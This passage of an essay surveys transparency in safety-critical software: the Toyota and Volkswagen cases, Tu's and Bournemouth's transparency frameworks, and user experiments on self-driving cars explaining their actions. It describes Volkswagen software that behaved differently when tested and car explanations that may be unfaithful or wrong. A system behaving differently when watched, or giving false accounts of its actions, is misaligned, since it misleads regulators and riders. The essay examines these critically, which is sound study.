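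The two reviews disagree less than it seems, because they answered different questions. NASA looked for a specific defect that could open the throttle by itself and leave no trace. A civil jury has to decide which explanation is more probable, and may consider how well the company wrote its software. The program could fail dangerously even if NASA found no such defect. The disagreement is still a problem for anyone who expects open code to settle disputes, because both groups had access that the public will rarely get, and neither could point to a recording of the software going wrong. In the earlier notation, f : I → O, they could study f at length, but they lacked the inputs I and outputs O of the drive in question.

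### Volkswagen and the limits of a laboratory test

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, software in the company's diesel cars detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and switched the pollution controls to full effect. On ordinary roads, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, before any outsider had read the code. In 2017, Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis of the firmware, the software stored in the engine's computer, which explained how the deception worked.

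The road tests succeeded because the researchers changed the program's input. Regulators had checked its output under conditions its programmers knew in advance, so the program could be written to detect a test, pass it, and behave differently afterwards. A test drive through ordinary traffic was harder to detect. But exhaust measurements could show only that something was wrong. To determine whether the cause was deliberate cheating or a badly tuned engine, someone had to read the code or get the company to admit what it had done.

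The same approach would have been much less useful against Toyota's problem. The effects of Volkswagen's software appeared on ordinary journeys, so a few cars and a few trips were enough to detect them. But NASA put reports of unintended acceleration in Toyotas at about one for every 100,000 vehicles a year, or one in 1.4 billion miles, and its team found no car that reproduced the serious form of the problem naturally and repeatedly. An outsider with a video camera could probably show that a self-driving car brakes for shadows every week, but would need a record from inside the car if it did so only once in its life.

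The Volkswagen case also illustrates a problem Leite had foreseen, that a program's documents may not match what it does. A buyer in 2014 who wanted to know whether the car was clean could have found official test results that were public, easy to read and relevant, but gave the wrong answer.

### Tu's definition and its tests

In *Transparency in Software Engineering*, Yu-Cheng Tu (2014) of the University of Auckland criticized existing definitions of transparency for offering nothing to measure. For Tu, a software system is transparent to the extent that stakeholders can get their questions about it answered from what they are able to learn, at any stage from planning to retirement. Tu divides this into three attributes. Information is accessible if people can get it easily, understandable if people with reasonable knowledge can follow it, and relevant if it suits what they expect to learn.

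The definition is much shorter than the Rio catalogue of 28 qualities, and a researcher can test it by giving people a document and some questions. It also allows the same document to be transparent to an engineer and opaque to a passenger, which seems right. However, the three attributes don't include accuracy, which two participants in Tu's survey suggested adding. The Volkswagen buyer, who was misled about the car's emissions, is an example of why accuracy matters.

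Tu ran the survey online between October 2010 and March 2011, asking 28 questions about communication in software projects and the word "transparency". Invitations went to 40 software engineering graduates, several software professionals in New Zealand and a mailing list at the university's medical faculty. Of the 43 people who began the questionnaire, 21 gave usable complete answers, and 20 of these worked in software development.

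The participants reported how often they ran into six communication problems when receiving information and, separately, when giving it. The table shows the share who answered "frequently" or "always".

| Problem with the information | When receiving it | When giving it |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to find or obtain | 48% | 33% |
| It is not what the receiver needs | 48% | 10% |
| It contains errors | 43% | 29% |
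| There are too many managers and clients to deal with | 33% | 14% |
| It is hard to understand | 29% | 48% |
| People don't know what to look for, or what to give | 24% | 10% |

Tu counted problems of access, understanding and relevance as transparency problems. Of the 21 participants, 17 met at least one of them frequently or always, and four did not. Tu then tested whether this could easily happen by chance if only half of all such people had frequent problems. The probability of finding four or fewer people without them is

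P(X ≤ 4) = (1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 + 5,985) / 2²¹ ≈ 0.004

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of choosing 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 people out of 21. The result is well below the usual limit of 0.05, so Tu concluded that a majority of stakeholders frequently have transparency problems.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks. Participants were counted if they reported any of six problems, three in each of two roles. If each problem independently troubled only a quarter of people, about 82% (1 − 0.75⁶) would still report at least one, almost exactly the share Tu found (17 of 21, or 81%). No single problem in the table affected as many as half of the participants. The sample was also small and included only people who were willing to answer.

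The second row of the table shows that ten of the 21 participants often received information that was not what they needed, but only two thought that they often gave such information to others. People seem to notice irrelevant information mainly when they receive it. If companies behave in the same way, a carmaker could publish a great deal in good faith without answering the questions that a pedestrian or a crash investigator would ask. With so few participants this is only a hint, though Tu also reports a statistically significant overall difference, with people meeting communication problems more often as receivers than as givers.

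In the survey, about three-quarters of participants thought Tu's definition was important for learning about a project, and 81% thought it important for communicating with others. One participant commented that they did not understand it. When asked which stakeholders required this kind of transparency, 86% named developers and 86% named clients. Regulators came last, at 48%. That ranking may be fair for an office program, but it would look odd for an implant or a car. It probably reflects the participants' jobs, since nearly all of them built software for a living.

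Tu followed the survey with a controlled experiment on requirements documents, using material provided by an organisation. Software practitioners and students worked with two kinds of document, one of which presented functional requirements more transparently than the other. Tu hypothesised that developers would answer questions about a system's requirements more effectively with the more transparent document, and the results supported this.

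This is better evidence than a vote or an opinion poll, since people had to use the documents. But the test may be circular, because Tu defines transparency by whether people can answer questions and then tests whether a transparent document helps them answer questions. The experiment is informative only to the extent that one can rate the documents on access, understanding and relevance before anyone uses them. If one can, the result gives engineers a reason to work on those three attributes. However, it applies only to written requirements and trained readers. Tu sensibly chose participants who needed no training in the notations, but this excludes most of the people a car could injure.

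### The receiver's side, and the harm that openness can do

Mahmood Hosseini and his colleagues at Bournemouth University also started from the person who needs the information. In *Towards Engineering Transparency as a Requirement in Socio-Technical Systems* (Hosseini, Shahri and colleagues, 2015), they argued that engineers should treat transparency as a requirement in its own right. They thought engineers usually handled it as a side issue of privacy, security or regulation. In *Engineering Transparency Requirements* (Hosseini, Shahri and colleagues, 2017), the basic unit is a short statement that one stakeholder wants information from another to make a decision. A customer might want an insurer's cancellation rules to decide whether to buy a policy.

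They developed four reference models, which are checklists of what an engineer should consider. The Guidant case, though not their own example, shows what each one contributes:

- The actors wheel covers who gives information to whom. Guidant had the failure reports, the FDA had two of them, and doctors and patients had none.
- The depth pyramid covers how much the information explains. The 25 reports are data. An account of how the device short-circuited would describe a process, and Guidant's reasons for staying silent would be a matter of policy.
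- The achievement spectrum covers the steps between publishing something and its being useful. Hosseini Moghaddam (2016), in *Engineering of Transparency Requirements in Business Information Systems*, his doctoral thesis, lists seven: availability, interpretation, accessibility, perception, understandability, acceptance and actionability. A patient who had read and believed the reports would still have needed a doctor's help to choose between the defect and the operation.
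- The last model covers the quality of the information. Reports that reached doctors three years late would have been accurate but of little use to Oukrop.

Hosseini and colleagues turned these models into a diagram language called TranspLan. An information exchange in TranspLan has two halves, one for the producer and one for the receiver:

((producer, information, production), (receiver, information, r))

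The engineer has to set r to obligatory, optional, restricted (the receiver should not have the information) or undecided. For the doctors' access to the failure reports, Guidant in effect chose "restricted", while Hauser would have insisted on "obligatory". Using the notation would not have settled who was right, but somebody at the company would have had to write the choice down.

They first tried to extend i*, a modelling language related to the NFR Framework, but gave up because it treats information only as a resource that passes between actors and can't describe its quality or meaning. They also question the Rio group's separation of information transparency from process transparency, arguing that being open about a process simply means giving information about it. But letting people examine a process is a stronger form of openness than telling them about it. Volkswagen, for example,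 could have given regulators a detailed but false description of how its engines controlled pollution.

The Bournemouth group's most useful contribution may be its attention to the harm transparency can do. In *Foundations for Transparency Requirements Engineering*, Hosseini, Shahri and colleagues (2016) warn of information overload, bias and unnecessary pressure on stakeholders. Their later framework includes nine kinds of analysis, some meant to find such effects in a diagram before anyone builds the system.

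Information overload is the easiest problem to recognise. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of lengthy terms and conditions on websites, which are public but almost useless to most people. The same could be true of a car's source code. A team of NASA specialists, with Toyota's help, needed four months to examine the code of one engine computer, so publishing it would do little for an ordinary driver unless someone qualified had the time and money to read it.

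Bias arises when information pushes people towards a poor decision. Guidant used this argument in its defence, saying it feared that frightened patients would choose an operation more dangerous than the defect. The company had an interest in saying so, but the risk was real. The Toyota investigation provides better evidence. When the press covered Toyota's problems, complaints about unintended acceleration rose immediately for all manufacturers, including those not in the news. NASA warned that voluntary reports may not allow accurate estimates of how often such incidents happen. Publicity about a fault can thus distort the figures that investigators need to assess it. This is a better reason to collect data automatically and publish it with some context than to keep it secret.

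Pressure on stakeholders could affect how engineers document their work. A developer who knows that strangers will read every design decision may document each one more carefully, or may avoid writing down doubts. Omitting doubts would be particularly harmful in a safety-critical project, where a written doubt may be the only early warning. The Bournemouth studies do not measure which reaction is more common.

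Hosseini Moghaddam evaluated the language in two case studies, one on how a university marks its students' work. Such studies can show whether analysts understand the diagrams and whether the diagrams bring out needs that people had not mentioned. They involve no danger to life, and the people concerned can ask for more information if the first answer doesn't satisfy them. After a car crash, however, the most important receiver of the information may be dead, and an investigator can't recover data that the car didn't record.

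Neither Tu nor the Bournemouth group tested whether openness helps people find a dangerous fault. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in a program, giving one group of investigators the code and logs and another group only the car, and counting the faults each group finds. NASA's engineers did something close to the first group's part when they spent months studying Toyota's software. But nobody had planted a fault, so when the engineers found nothing, nobody could tell how much they might have missed.

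## The argument for transparent self-driving cars, 2018 to 2022

In August 2018, Luiz Marcio Cysneiros, Majid Raffi and Julio Cesar Leite applied the Rio group's idea to self-driving cars in *Software Transparency as a Key Requirement for Self-Driving Cars*. They presented the paper at a requirements engineering conference in Banff, Canada, five months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the disputes over implants, throttles and diesel engines, people had demanded to see the software after something went wrong. Cysneiros, Raffi and Leite argued for openness before most people had ridden in a driverless car, partly because they thought openness would make people willing to use one.

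The booklet for the conference, RE'18 (2018), lists the paper in a track for early-stage ideas, which accepted nine papers, 24% of submissions. Two days earlier, according to the programme, Leite gave a workshop keynote on using transparency to reverse the "prevalence of code over models". Krzysztof Czarnecki's closing keynote at the conference also used automated driving as its example, but Czarnecki described safety assurance as the immediate major challenge.

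### Trust, acceptance and responsibility

The argument has three premises: transparency makes people trust a car, trust makes them accept it, and transparency helps establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Electronic Design's *Software Considerations in Modern Vehicles* (2020), an article for engineers, quotes the 2018 paper's statement of the first two, that cars that are transparent in their operations "will increase consumer trust", which is pivotal to acceptance and will "pave the way for its commercialization and daily use". Cysneiros and Leite summarised the paper more cautiously in 2020, writing that transparency may play an essential role in people's willingness to buy and use self-driving cars, and may also matter in legal disputes, which designers should expect and prepare for.

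The first premise needs a condition, because openness gives people a reason to trust a car only if they like what they see. Suppose two taxi companies publish every needless hard stop. One company's cars make one every 50,000 kilometres and the other's every 500 (both figures are invented). The companies are equally transparent, but an attentive public would trust the first more and the second less. A safer claim is that transparency makes trust depend on how the car performs. Trust of that kind is a better goal than trust alone, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy the car.

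The second premise is plausible, especially where a mistake could kill someone. Cysneiros and Leite cite a poll in which 70% of Canadians were comfortable with AI scheduling appointments, but only 39% with AI piloting a vehicle. The poll supports the idea that people hesitate more when their safety is at stake, but it doesn't show that openness would change their minds. Researchers have since tested whether it does in experiments with riders.

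The quoted sentence also narrows the group whose trust matters from citizens, Leite's usual subject, to consumers. Consumers who distrust a car can refuse to buy it, but pedestrians still have to cross the road in front of it. The two groups may even want opposite things. Kwan and colleagues cite a 2016 press report that Mercedes-Benz would design its self-driving cars to put the safety of occupants before that of pedestrians. They understand why this would appeal to buyers but call it ethically dubious. Much of the public debate at the time was about similar dilemmas over whom a car should hit, usually versions of the trolley problem. If a carmaker published such a rule, buyers and pedestrians could at least argue about it, but there is no reason to expect both to trust the car more.

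The third premise doesn't depend on trust. Kwan and colleagues accept that software will sometimes fail and argue that transparency can then help to determine liability, including in criminal cases. The Toyota investigation supports this, because NASA had the code but no record of the drives in question. A good log rules out some false accounts of a crash, but a court also needs a legal rule for assigning responsibility. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) question how far explainability can solve the problem of responsibility for decisions made by algorithms. Even if a log proves that a car mistook a pedestrian for a plastic bag, the court still has to choose among the carmaker, the supplier of the perception software, the taxi company that sent the car out in heavy rain and perhaps a human supervisor who looked away.

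The meaning of "transparency" also shifts in Electronic Design's article. It begins with an Audi study that found consumers want more transparency and better access to tests and research, but then recommends tools that let manufacturers understand their own cars. Manufacturers need these tools because a modern car can contain over 100 million lines of code and more than 100 small computers, often from different suppliers. At the article's expected rate of 15 bugs per 10,000 lines, such a car would have about 150,000 bugs. The article sensibly recommends checking that the software on the road is still the software that passed certification. But a manufacturer could do all this without showing anything to consumers or pedestrians. If the argument is about public trust, someone outside the company has to see the results.

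### One branch of the graph: auditability and a perception log

A small softgoal graph shows what the requirement might mean for the engineers. It is an invented example in the NFR Framework's notation and does not come from the 2018 paper.

Traceability is one of the five qualities listed under auditability in the transparency catalogue. De Albuquerque and colleagues made their court software traceable by having it log every change. The equivalent for a car's perception is a log that records, ten times a second, every object the car has detected, with the object's class, position and speed and the software's confidence in the class. The log also records the time and the software version. It has a help link to traceability, which has a help link to auditability.

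The log conflicts with three other softgoals:

- Privacy. Even without pictures, a log that places someone at the same kerb at 8:10 every weekday could identify her when combined with other records.
- Trade secrets. A competitor could learn which classes of object the software distinguishes, at what range and how reliably.
- Security. An attacker could search the log for things that the car misclassifies, and use them to make it stop or to hide an obstacle from it.

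The developer can add further operationalizations to reduce these conflicts. The table shows each one's direct links to the four softgoals. A dash means no important effect.

| Operationalization | Auditability | Privacy | Trade secrets | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log detected objects throughout the drive | help | hurt | hurt | hurt |
| Save camera images, but only around hard stops and collisions | help | hurt | – | – |
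| Let only accredited investigators read the records | hurt | help | help | help |
| Sign each entry digitally, so that later changes show | help | – | – | help |

If the developer accepts all four, the evidence on every softgoal in the table is mixed, and she has to decide.

The developer can make one of the decisions easier by asking who should be able to audit the car. If only investigators have access, a crash investigator can still check the car but a pedestrian can't. If she splits the softgoal into "auditability for investigators" and "auditability for the public", the first has no evidence against it and the restriction hurts only the second. The disagreement is then clearly about what the public should be able to see.

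The graph doesn't show who should win that disagreement. Leite describes requirements as the result of a continuing political negotiation in which organisations use their power. The carmaker employs the developer and owns the trade secrets, while the pedestrian probably takes no part in the negotiation. A softgoal for the public's needs may disappear from the graph unless a regulator or someone else insists on it.

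ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a case that would be hard for this design. An unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a young girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. The question is what information the vehicle should have recorded.

If the car's perception software had missed Molly, the perception log would contain no entry for her. Nothing would have made the car brake hard, and if it had also failed to register the impact, it wouldn't have saved the camera images. The images are most likely to be missing when perception has failed badly, which is when an investigator needs them most. The developer could add an impact sensor independent of the perception software, though a light blow might not trigger it. Or she could save all the images for a few days, which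 would cover Molly's case but also record everyone else on the street. ITU's report deals with the ethics and law of continual monitoring. The conflict between auditability and privacy is hard to avoid in Molly's case because a log of detections can't replace raw images when the software misses someone.

### Socially responsible software and the trust catalogue

Cysneiros and Leite broadened the argument in 2020 with the idea of socially responsible software. They borrowed from corporate social responsibility, in which companies consider their effects on society as well as their profits. They chose 22 of 112 publications in that field to review, and used them to draw a first softgoal graph with trust as its main goal. Ethics, safety, privacy and security each help build trust. Transparency helps people see that the software has these qualities, and can support a company in a legal dispute.

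Kwan, Cysneiros and Leite extended this into a trust catalogue in 2021. They searched for publications that combined words such as "trust", "transparency" and "ethics" with words such as "software", "regulation" and "corporate social responsibility". They found 103 and, after reading the abstracts, kept 36 that discussed how trust relates to transparency, ethics or both. They then used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers build categories from the texts instead of starting with a hypothesis.

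They first marked the important concepts in each article and recorded them in a matrix. Next they looked for solutions and for relations between concepts, and finally they linked everything to trust. For each link they recorded whether the effect was positive or negative, how strong it was and which article supported it. If an article described a course of action, it became an operationalization in the graph; otherwise it became a softgoal. The result has eight categories:

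- corporate social responsibility
- reputation
- trust inside the company
- ethically motivated practices
- ethically motivated guidelines and regulation
- ethical design
- transparency in operations
- transparency in design

Kwan and colleagues found only limited agreement about transparency. They conclude that transparency generally helps trust and harms it only in special circumstances, but several of those circumstances could easily apply to a carmaker.

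One is false transparency, where an organisation publishes only the good news. For example, a carmaker might report how far its cars had driven without a crash but not how often a human had to intervene. Kwan and colleagues also cite a study arguing that Wikipedia's editing process is very open but its editors' identities are not, and that this appearance of transparency ultimately harms its legitimacy.

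Kwan and colleagues cite work by Felzmann and others suggesting that explanations make people uneasy and less trusting if they are too vague or too specific. For most riders, "The vehicle detected an event" is too vague and a list of 40 objects with coordinates is too specific. An investigator would prefer the list, so the car needs at least two forms of disclosure.

Other research that the catalogue draws on suggests that companies earn more trust by exchanging information with the people concerned than by publishing it one way, which they usually do because a regulation requires it. A carmaker might therefore gain more trust by answering a pedestrian's complaint about a particular stop than by publishing an annual report. The report may still do more for safety, since an analyst can use it to compare whole fleets.

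Bachmann and colleagues, whom Kwan and colleagues cite, raise a harder problem in their research on how organisations repair lost trust. Transparency can repair trust only if people already believe that the organisation's reports are honest and complete. This makes the first premise partly circular. A trusted company can strengthen its position by publishing its logs, but people may suspect a distrusted company of having edited them. Digital signatures would help reveal later changes to the logs, but not events that the car never recorded. Independent inspection is a better remedy. Kwan and colleagues describe how a parliamentary inquiry helped to restore trust in discredited auditing firms because the public trusted the people who ran it.

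The catalogue is more useful as a list of possible effects than as evidence of their size. Most of its sources are about businesses such as social networks, food producers and microfinance lenders. Kwan and colleagues assume that trust in a company carries over to its products. This is uncertain for self-driving cars, since someone might admire the company and still refuse to ride without a driver. They also acknowledge that the graphs may reflect their own views. One of them did the coding alone, and the other two reviewed the graphs.

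They leave it to future work to test whether the catalogue is effective. They illustrate its use with a thought experiment about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which outsiders harvested Facebook users' personal data without permission. They suggest that Facebook might have kept its users' trust if it had used catalogues like theirs, but admit that this is conjecture. They do cite studies in which similar catalogues helped engineers find and meet non-functional requirements. For a car, a stronger test would be to give the catalogue to one of two design teams and compare how accurately people judged each team's car.

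### Explainability as a requirement of its own

Other requirements researchers made a similar case for explainability, a system's ability to give people reasons for its behaviour that they can understand. Maximilian Köhl and colleagues argued in 2019 that engineers should treat explainability as a non-functional requirement. On their account, an explanation must make a particular group of people understand a particular aspect of the system in a particular context. Engineers therefore have to be more specific than requiring a car to be "explainable", for example by requiring that a rider without technical training understand within a few seconds why the car has stopped.

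This is more precise than most of the transparency catalogue and close to Tu's idea that people should be able to answer their questions. In their 2018 framework, Hosseini and colleagues ask engineers to analyse the medium that carries the information as well as the people who receive it. A spoken sentence might suit the rider, but a pedestrian wouldn't hear it through the closed windows.

Explainability and transparency overlap, but a system can have one without the other. A company could publish every number in a learned driving system's neural network, and the system would be open to inspection without being explainable. Another company could keep its software secret and have the car announce, "I stopped for a cyclist." The rider can understand this reason but can't check it, and it may be untrue. Explanations help most with transparency when they are faithful, meaning that they identify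 what actually produced the behaviour, and when someone can compare them with a record.

Researchers disagree about whether explainability belongs under transparency or the reverse. The Rio catalogue puts explanation under auditability, and so under transparency. Requirements researchers in Hannover also treated explainability as a way to achieve transparency, but noted a lack of studies on how the two are related. *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2022) considers both qualities together and studies the ethical guidelines that organisations use. Such guidelines can show what an organisation has promised, but engineers can't test a promise to explain until it is turned into a requirement. For the braking car, that requirement would have to specify who receives the explanation, what it covers and how soon it arrives.

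The Rio group also took up explainability. In *Explainability in a Time of Socially Responsible Software*, Portugal, Cysneiros and Leite (2022) modelled a futuristic kitchen to find out what makes explainability hard to design for. They called it a first probe. A kitchen is a sensible place to start because a cook who doesn't understand an explanation can usually wait and ask again, while a rider whose car has stopped on a motorway may not have time to.

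Liaskos, Mylopoulos and colleagues, in *Modeling and Reasoning about Explanation Requirements using Goal Models*, link explanations to a more limited kind of trust. They want explanations to help people trust that a system complies with its objectives and limitations. For example, a rider might reasonably trust a car to stay within its approved area and speed without trusting it to handle snow, and an explanation that mentioned the limit would help her distinguish the two.

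### Deserved trust or more sales

The sentence from the 2018 paper presents commercialization as a welcome result. Kwan and colleagues are just as open about their commercial aims, and hope the catalogue will help companies handle costly litigation, attract new clients and keep existing ones. A critic could fairly object that this makes transparency a sales technique. If the aim is to increase trust, a carmaker might choose whatever disclosure reassures people most, even if the car is unsafe.

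Cysneiros, Kwan and Leite would probably reply that reassurance without substance doesn't last. They explicitly reject false transparency, and they treat high quality standards as an ethical duty where software can kill. They also warn about overreliance, or trust that the technology doesn't deserve. When people discover that their trust was misplaced, the loss of trust can be "catastrophic". A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a commercial reason to build a car that deserves their trust.

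This reply is reasonable, but it depends on people finding out about problems. Guidant and Volkswagen both kept selling their products while their customers knew nothing of the problems with them. Kwan and colleagues themselves note that people's view of a company's social performance may not reflect its actual results. A rare fault in a car's software could stay hidden until after the managers who benefit from hiding it have left their jobs.

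The catalogue's structure has the same weakness. Because trust is the main goal, Kwan and colleagues draw overreliance as hurting trust. But a rider who trusts an unsafe car is in danger while her trust is still high, before anyone discovers the mistake. Safety had its own place in the 2020 graph but isn't one of the eight categories of 2021.

Engineers would fix much of this by aiming for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the car is, instead of simply "trust". Suppose a published log shows that a car often fails to detect cyclists at dusk. A developer using the existing catalogue would have a reason not to publish the log because it lowers trust, but publishing it improves calibrated trust because riders and cyclists learn when to be careful. The catalogue's warnings about vague, excessive and selective disclosure would still apply, since all three can mislead people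 about the car. However, the company might sell fewer cars, so not every company would have a commercial reason to disclose. A regulator would then have to require disclosure from companies with something to hide.

### Later requirements work on vehicles

Some later work does aim for calibrated trust. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of research on explainable vehicles, defines transparency as how far people can observe and predict a system's operations. It treats transparency as a precondition for accountability and says that vehicles should communicate their decisions, reasons and plans in time for people to reach an appropriate level of trust.

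The review also ties the requirement to the level of automation. When a level 3 car hands control back to the driver, information about the handover is critical to safety. At level 5, the review suggests that transparency may not be critical to safety and may mainly increase trust and comfort. This seems right for a rider, who can do little about the driving, but not for other people who depend on the car. A pedestrian still needs to know whether the car will move. Investigators of a level 5 fleet would also need good records to find a fault before it caused another crash. They would perhaps need them more than at level 3, because no driver could describe what happened.

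*Explanations for Lawyers* takes up the third premise of the 2018 argument. It sets out a plan to identify the types of explanation that lawyers need in litigation over autonomous systems, including some whose decision-making is largely hidden. The need for this research suggests that the premise about courts was incomplete. A record made for debugging may not answer a lawyer's questions. It may help an engineer find which part failed, but a lawyer may want to know whether the company had seen the same failure before, which no log from a single car could show.

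*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes another way to build trust, which doesn't require a carmaker to open its code. A program called RoTRA makes recommendations to a car based on the local road rules. RoTRA makes no assumptions about how a car interprets the world, so different manufacturers could use it. A regulator could also use a virtual driving test to check whether a car follows the recommendations appropriately, so the carmaker could demonstrate that the car obeys the law without revealing its trade secrets.

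This would be easier to enforce than a general demand for transparency, because a regulator can pass or fail a car on each rule, but it would help an investigator less after a crash. A car might pass the virtual test and behave differently in traffic, as Volkswagen's engines did, or it might follow a correct rule after misreading the road. If its perception software had failed to detect Molly, even perfect advice about pedestrians would not have made it stop.

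## Experiments on explaining the car to people, 2014 to 2026

Cysneiros, Raffi and Leite expected transparency to make people trust self-driving cars. Experimenters have mostly tested a narrower version of this idea by having a car give someone a reason for what it is doing, then asking the person to fill in a questionnaire. Few have tried to check whether the car deserved the trust, which is harder to do.

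### What the car announces, and when

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested what a car should announce before it brakes by itself. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a Stanford University simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The car braked automatically in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian stepped into the road. One group heard "Car is braking" about a second beforehand, which told them what the car was doing. Another heard "Obstacle ahead", which told them why. A third group heard both messages in one sentence, and the fourth heard nothing.

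Drivers who heard a reason accepted the system more readily, rating it higher on words such as "intelligent" and "reliable". Those who heard both parts drove most safely, running off the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for drivers who heard only "Car is braking". Koo and colleagues suspect that "Car is braking" on its own encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which was still their job. But the drivers who heard both parts also reported the most negative feelings, perhaps because the longer message gave them too much to think about in an emergency.

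The result on driving is fragile. Koo and colleagues compared six measures of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on running off the road. Their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, but a standard correction for six tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.05/6 ≈ 0.008. The experiment is better evidence about attitudes, which matter more for a taxi rider who can't steer. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that the carmaker Nissan supported the research.

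Later experiments seemed to conflict on whether explanations raise trust. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) suggested timing as a possible reason. In the studies where explanations had raised trust or acceptance, the car gave them before it acted. In a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, the explanation came afterwards, and it improved people's understanding without significantly raising their trust.

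Du and colleagues tested when a car should explain its actions. At the University of Michigan, 32 participants sat in a Nissan sedan with screens in front and behind while the simulated car drove itself. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive. The car explained nothing on one drive, gave its reason seven seconds before acting on another, and gave its reason within a second after acting on another. On the remaining drive, it explained what it intended to do and then asked for permission.

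Participants trusted the car significantly more when it explained itself before acting than in any of the other three drives. But when Du and colleagues averaged the "before" and "after" drives, they found no significant difference in trust from the drive without an explanation (p = 0.48). Neither anxiety nor mental workload changed significantly. Asking for permission didn't raise the trust ratings, and participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that explained and went ahead. Yet when they ranked the four drives by trust, they ranked these two about equally.

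Some of the lost trust may be due to one of the events, a truck that had stopped abruptly. Du and colleagues varied the order of the types of event, but according to their list, each drive had its own set of events. One of the late explanations covered the truck, while the early ones covered a slow, oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in seven seconds, the warning time that worked best in the experiment. It can announce a detour that early, but it usually can't announce a sudden hard stop, such as one for someone who has just stepped off the kerb.

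### How much detail, and when to stay silent

A well-timed explanation can still be too vague or too detailed. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when detailed explanations expose the car's mistakes. Their 39 participants took three simulated rides of about four minutes each in a virtual reality headset. On one ride, the spoken explanations were deliberately vague, calling a cyclist a "vehicle" and a red light a "traffic sign". On the other two, they were specific enough for people to hear when the car had misidentified something. One of these rides had a single wrong explanation out of 22, which called a car a van. The other had 12 wrong explanations out of 24, some of which confused pedestrians with cyclists. None of the mistakes affected the driving.

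The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

People were clearly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking the car's decisions. According to the paper's summary, vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but the results don't support this. The ride with vague explanations scored almost the same as the nearly correct one and did not differ significantly from the ride with many errors.

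An earlier paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), covers only the vague ride and the nearly correct one. It concludes that specific explanations made people want to take over more. The 2024 paper reports a significant difference in this wish only between the vague ride and the one with many errors. The two papers apparently use the same 39 people, so they count as one experiment, and it remains unsettled whether nearly correct specific explanations make people want to take over more. Neither paper includes a ride without explanations, so they can't show that explaining is better than saying nothing.

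Riders felt about as safe with vague explanations as with detailed and almost entirely correct ones, even though the vague explanations would have hidden any number of errors. This is troubling because it suggests that a carmaker could easily keep riders calm by being vague.

Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, compared speech with silence, but only for some events. The 41 participants sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car in virtual reality. At different times they watched the road, or used a phone to do a counting task with regular breaks or watch a video. On some rides the car spoke at every event. On the others it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

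Participants found the selective car's communication more appropriate and felt much less interrupted, but they trusted it no more and no less than the talkative car. Silence therefore seems harmless when nothing important is happening, and perhaps useful. However, Hamid and colleagues had chosen the response to each situation in advance. A real car would have to determine whether its passenger had seen the pedestrian or was absorbed in a film.

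Hamid and colleagues compared whole sets of rides, in which the selective car gave some messages immediately and delayed others. They didn't test a car that gave every explanation late, so their results don't necessarily conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that late explanations do little for trust.

### Wrong explanations

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study in which 232 people in the United States rated short videos of simulated drives. Each person saw nine situations, such as a pedestrian crossing in fog or a car cutting in, three times each. The driving was identical each time, but the car's explanation changed. One explanation was correct, such as that the car was braking for a pedestrian. Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third got both wrong, such as that the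 car was merging right for a cyclist when it was slowing for the pedestrian.

The first three rows of the table show average ratings from 0 to 10. The last row shows the share of answers in which people preferred to rely on the car rather than take control.

| Measure | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
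| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All the differences between versions were highly significant. Confidence in the car's driving was also about half a point lower when the action it wrongly announced would have caused a crash than when the error was harmless.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people lost confidence in the driving, which had not changed. But the viewers may have been reasonable. A car that announces a merge while braking has a fault somewhere, and a clip of 10 to 30 seconds is weak evidence that the fault is only in the explanation. If the planner and the explanations rely on the same perception software, calling a pedestrian a cyclist suggests that the driving may be faulty too. If a separate program writes the explanations afterwards, the driving may be fine. The viewer can't tell which design the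 car uses without knowing whether its explanations are faithful.

The experiment also made the errors easy to notice. People were watching the road and saw each situation with two other explanations, which would have alerted them to the differences. Kaufman and colleagues contrast driving with fields such as medical diagnosis, where a layperson usually can't spot a mistake. They cite Cabitza and colleagues, who found that non-experts using another kind of system tended to miss wrong explanations and believe them. Most adults can tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but only if they are looking, so a taxi passenger watching a video is more likely than Kaufman's participants to miss a wrong explanation and believe it.

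### Raising trust and calibrating it

An explanation can raise trust and still leave it worse calibrated, if it moves people's expectations further from how well the car really drives.

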